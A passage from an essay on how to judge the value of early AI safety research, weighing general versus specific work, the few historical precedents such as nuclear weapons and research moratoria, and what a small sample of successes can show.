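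It can be hard to tell beforehand whether a piece of work is general or a specific guess, which limits the value of advising people to do general work. MIRI chose mathematics partly because it hoped to find principles that would apply to any intelligent agent. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on particular video games with particular networks, which looked narrower but proved more general. A better guide may be how few assumptions the work needs and whether anyone can test it on a simple system that already exists. A concept can also last without being useful, because keeping it takes almost no effort.

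There are too few cases to support more than tentative lessons. AI Impacts lists four examples of early action, all about nuclear weapons, and one of them is a novel by H. G. Wells. *On Asilomars*, a post from Stanford Law School, counts only two clear cases of scientists calling for a halt to their own research until they could meet to discuss it, with several other contenders. Ord (2022), in a report on the development of the atomic bomb, says its history can offer useful hints but not a map, like another traveller's account of a journey "in a nearby land".

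Such a small sample can't show how often early work succeeds, though a single success is enough to refute the claim that it never achieves anything. If early work was useful in two cases out of three, someone who had previously considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely should now be 95% confident only that the true rate is between about 19% and 93%. Even this assumes a fair sample, and historians are more likely to write about dramatic efforts than about those that quietly failed or made a danger disappear.
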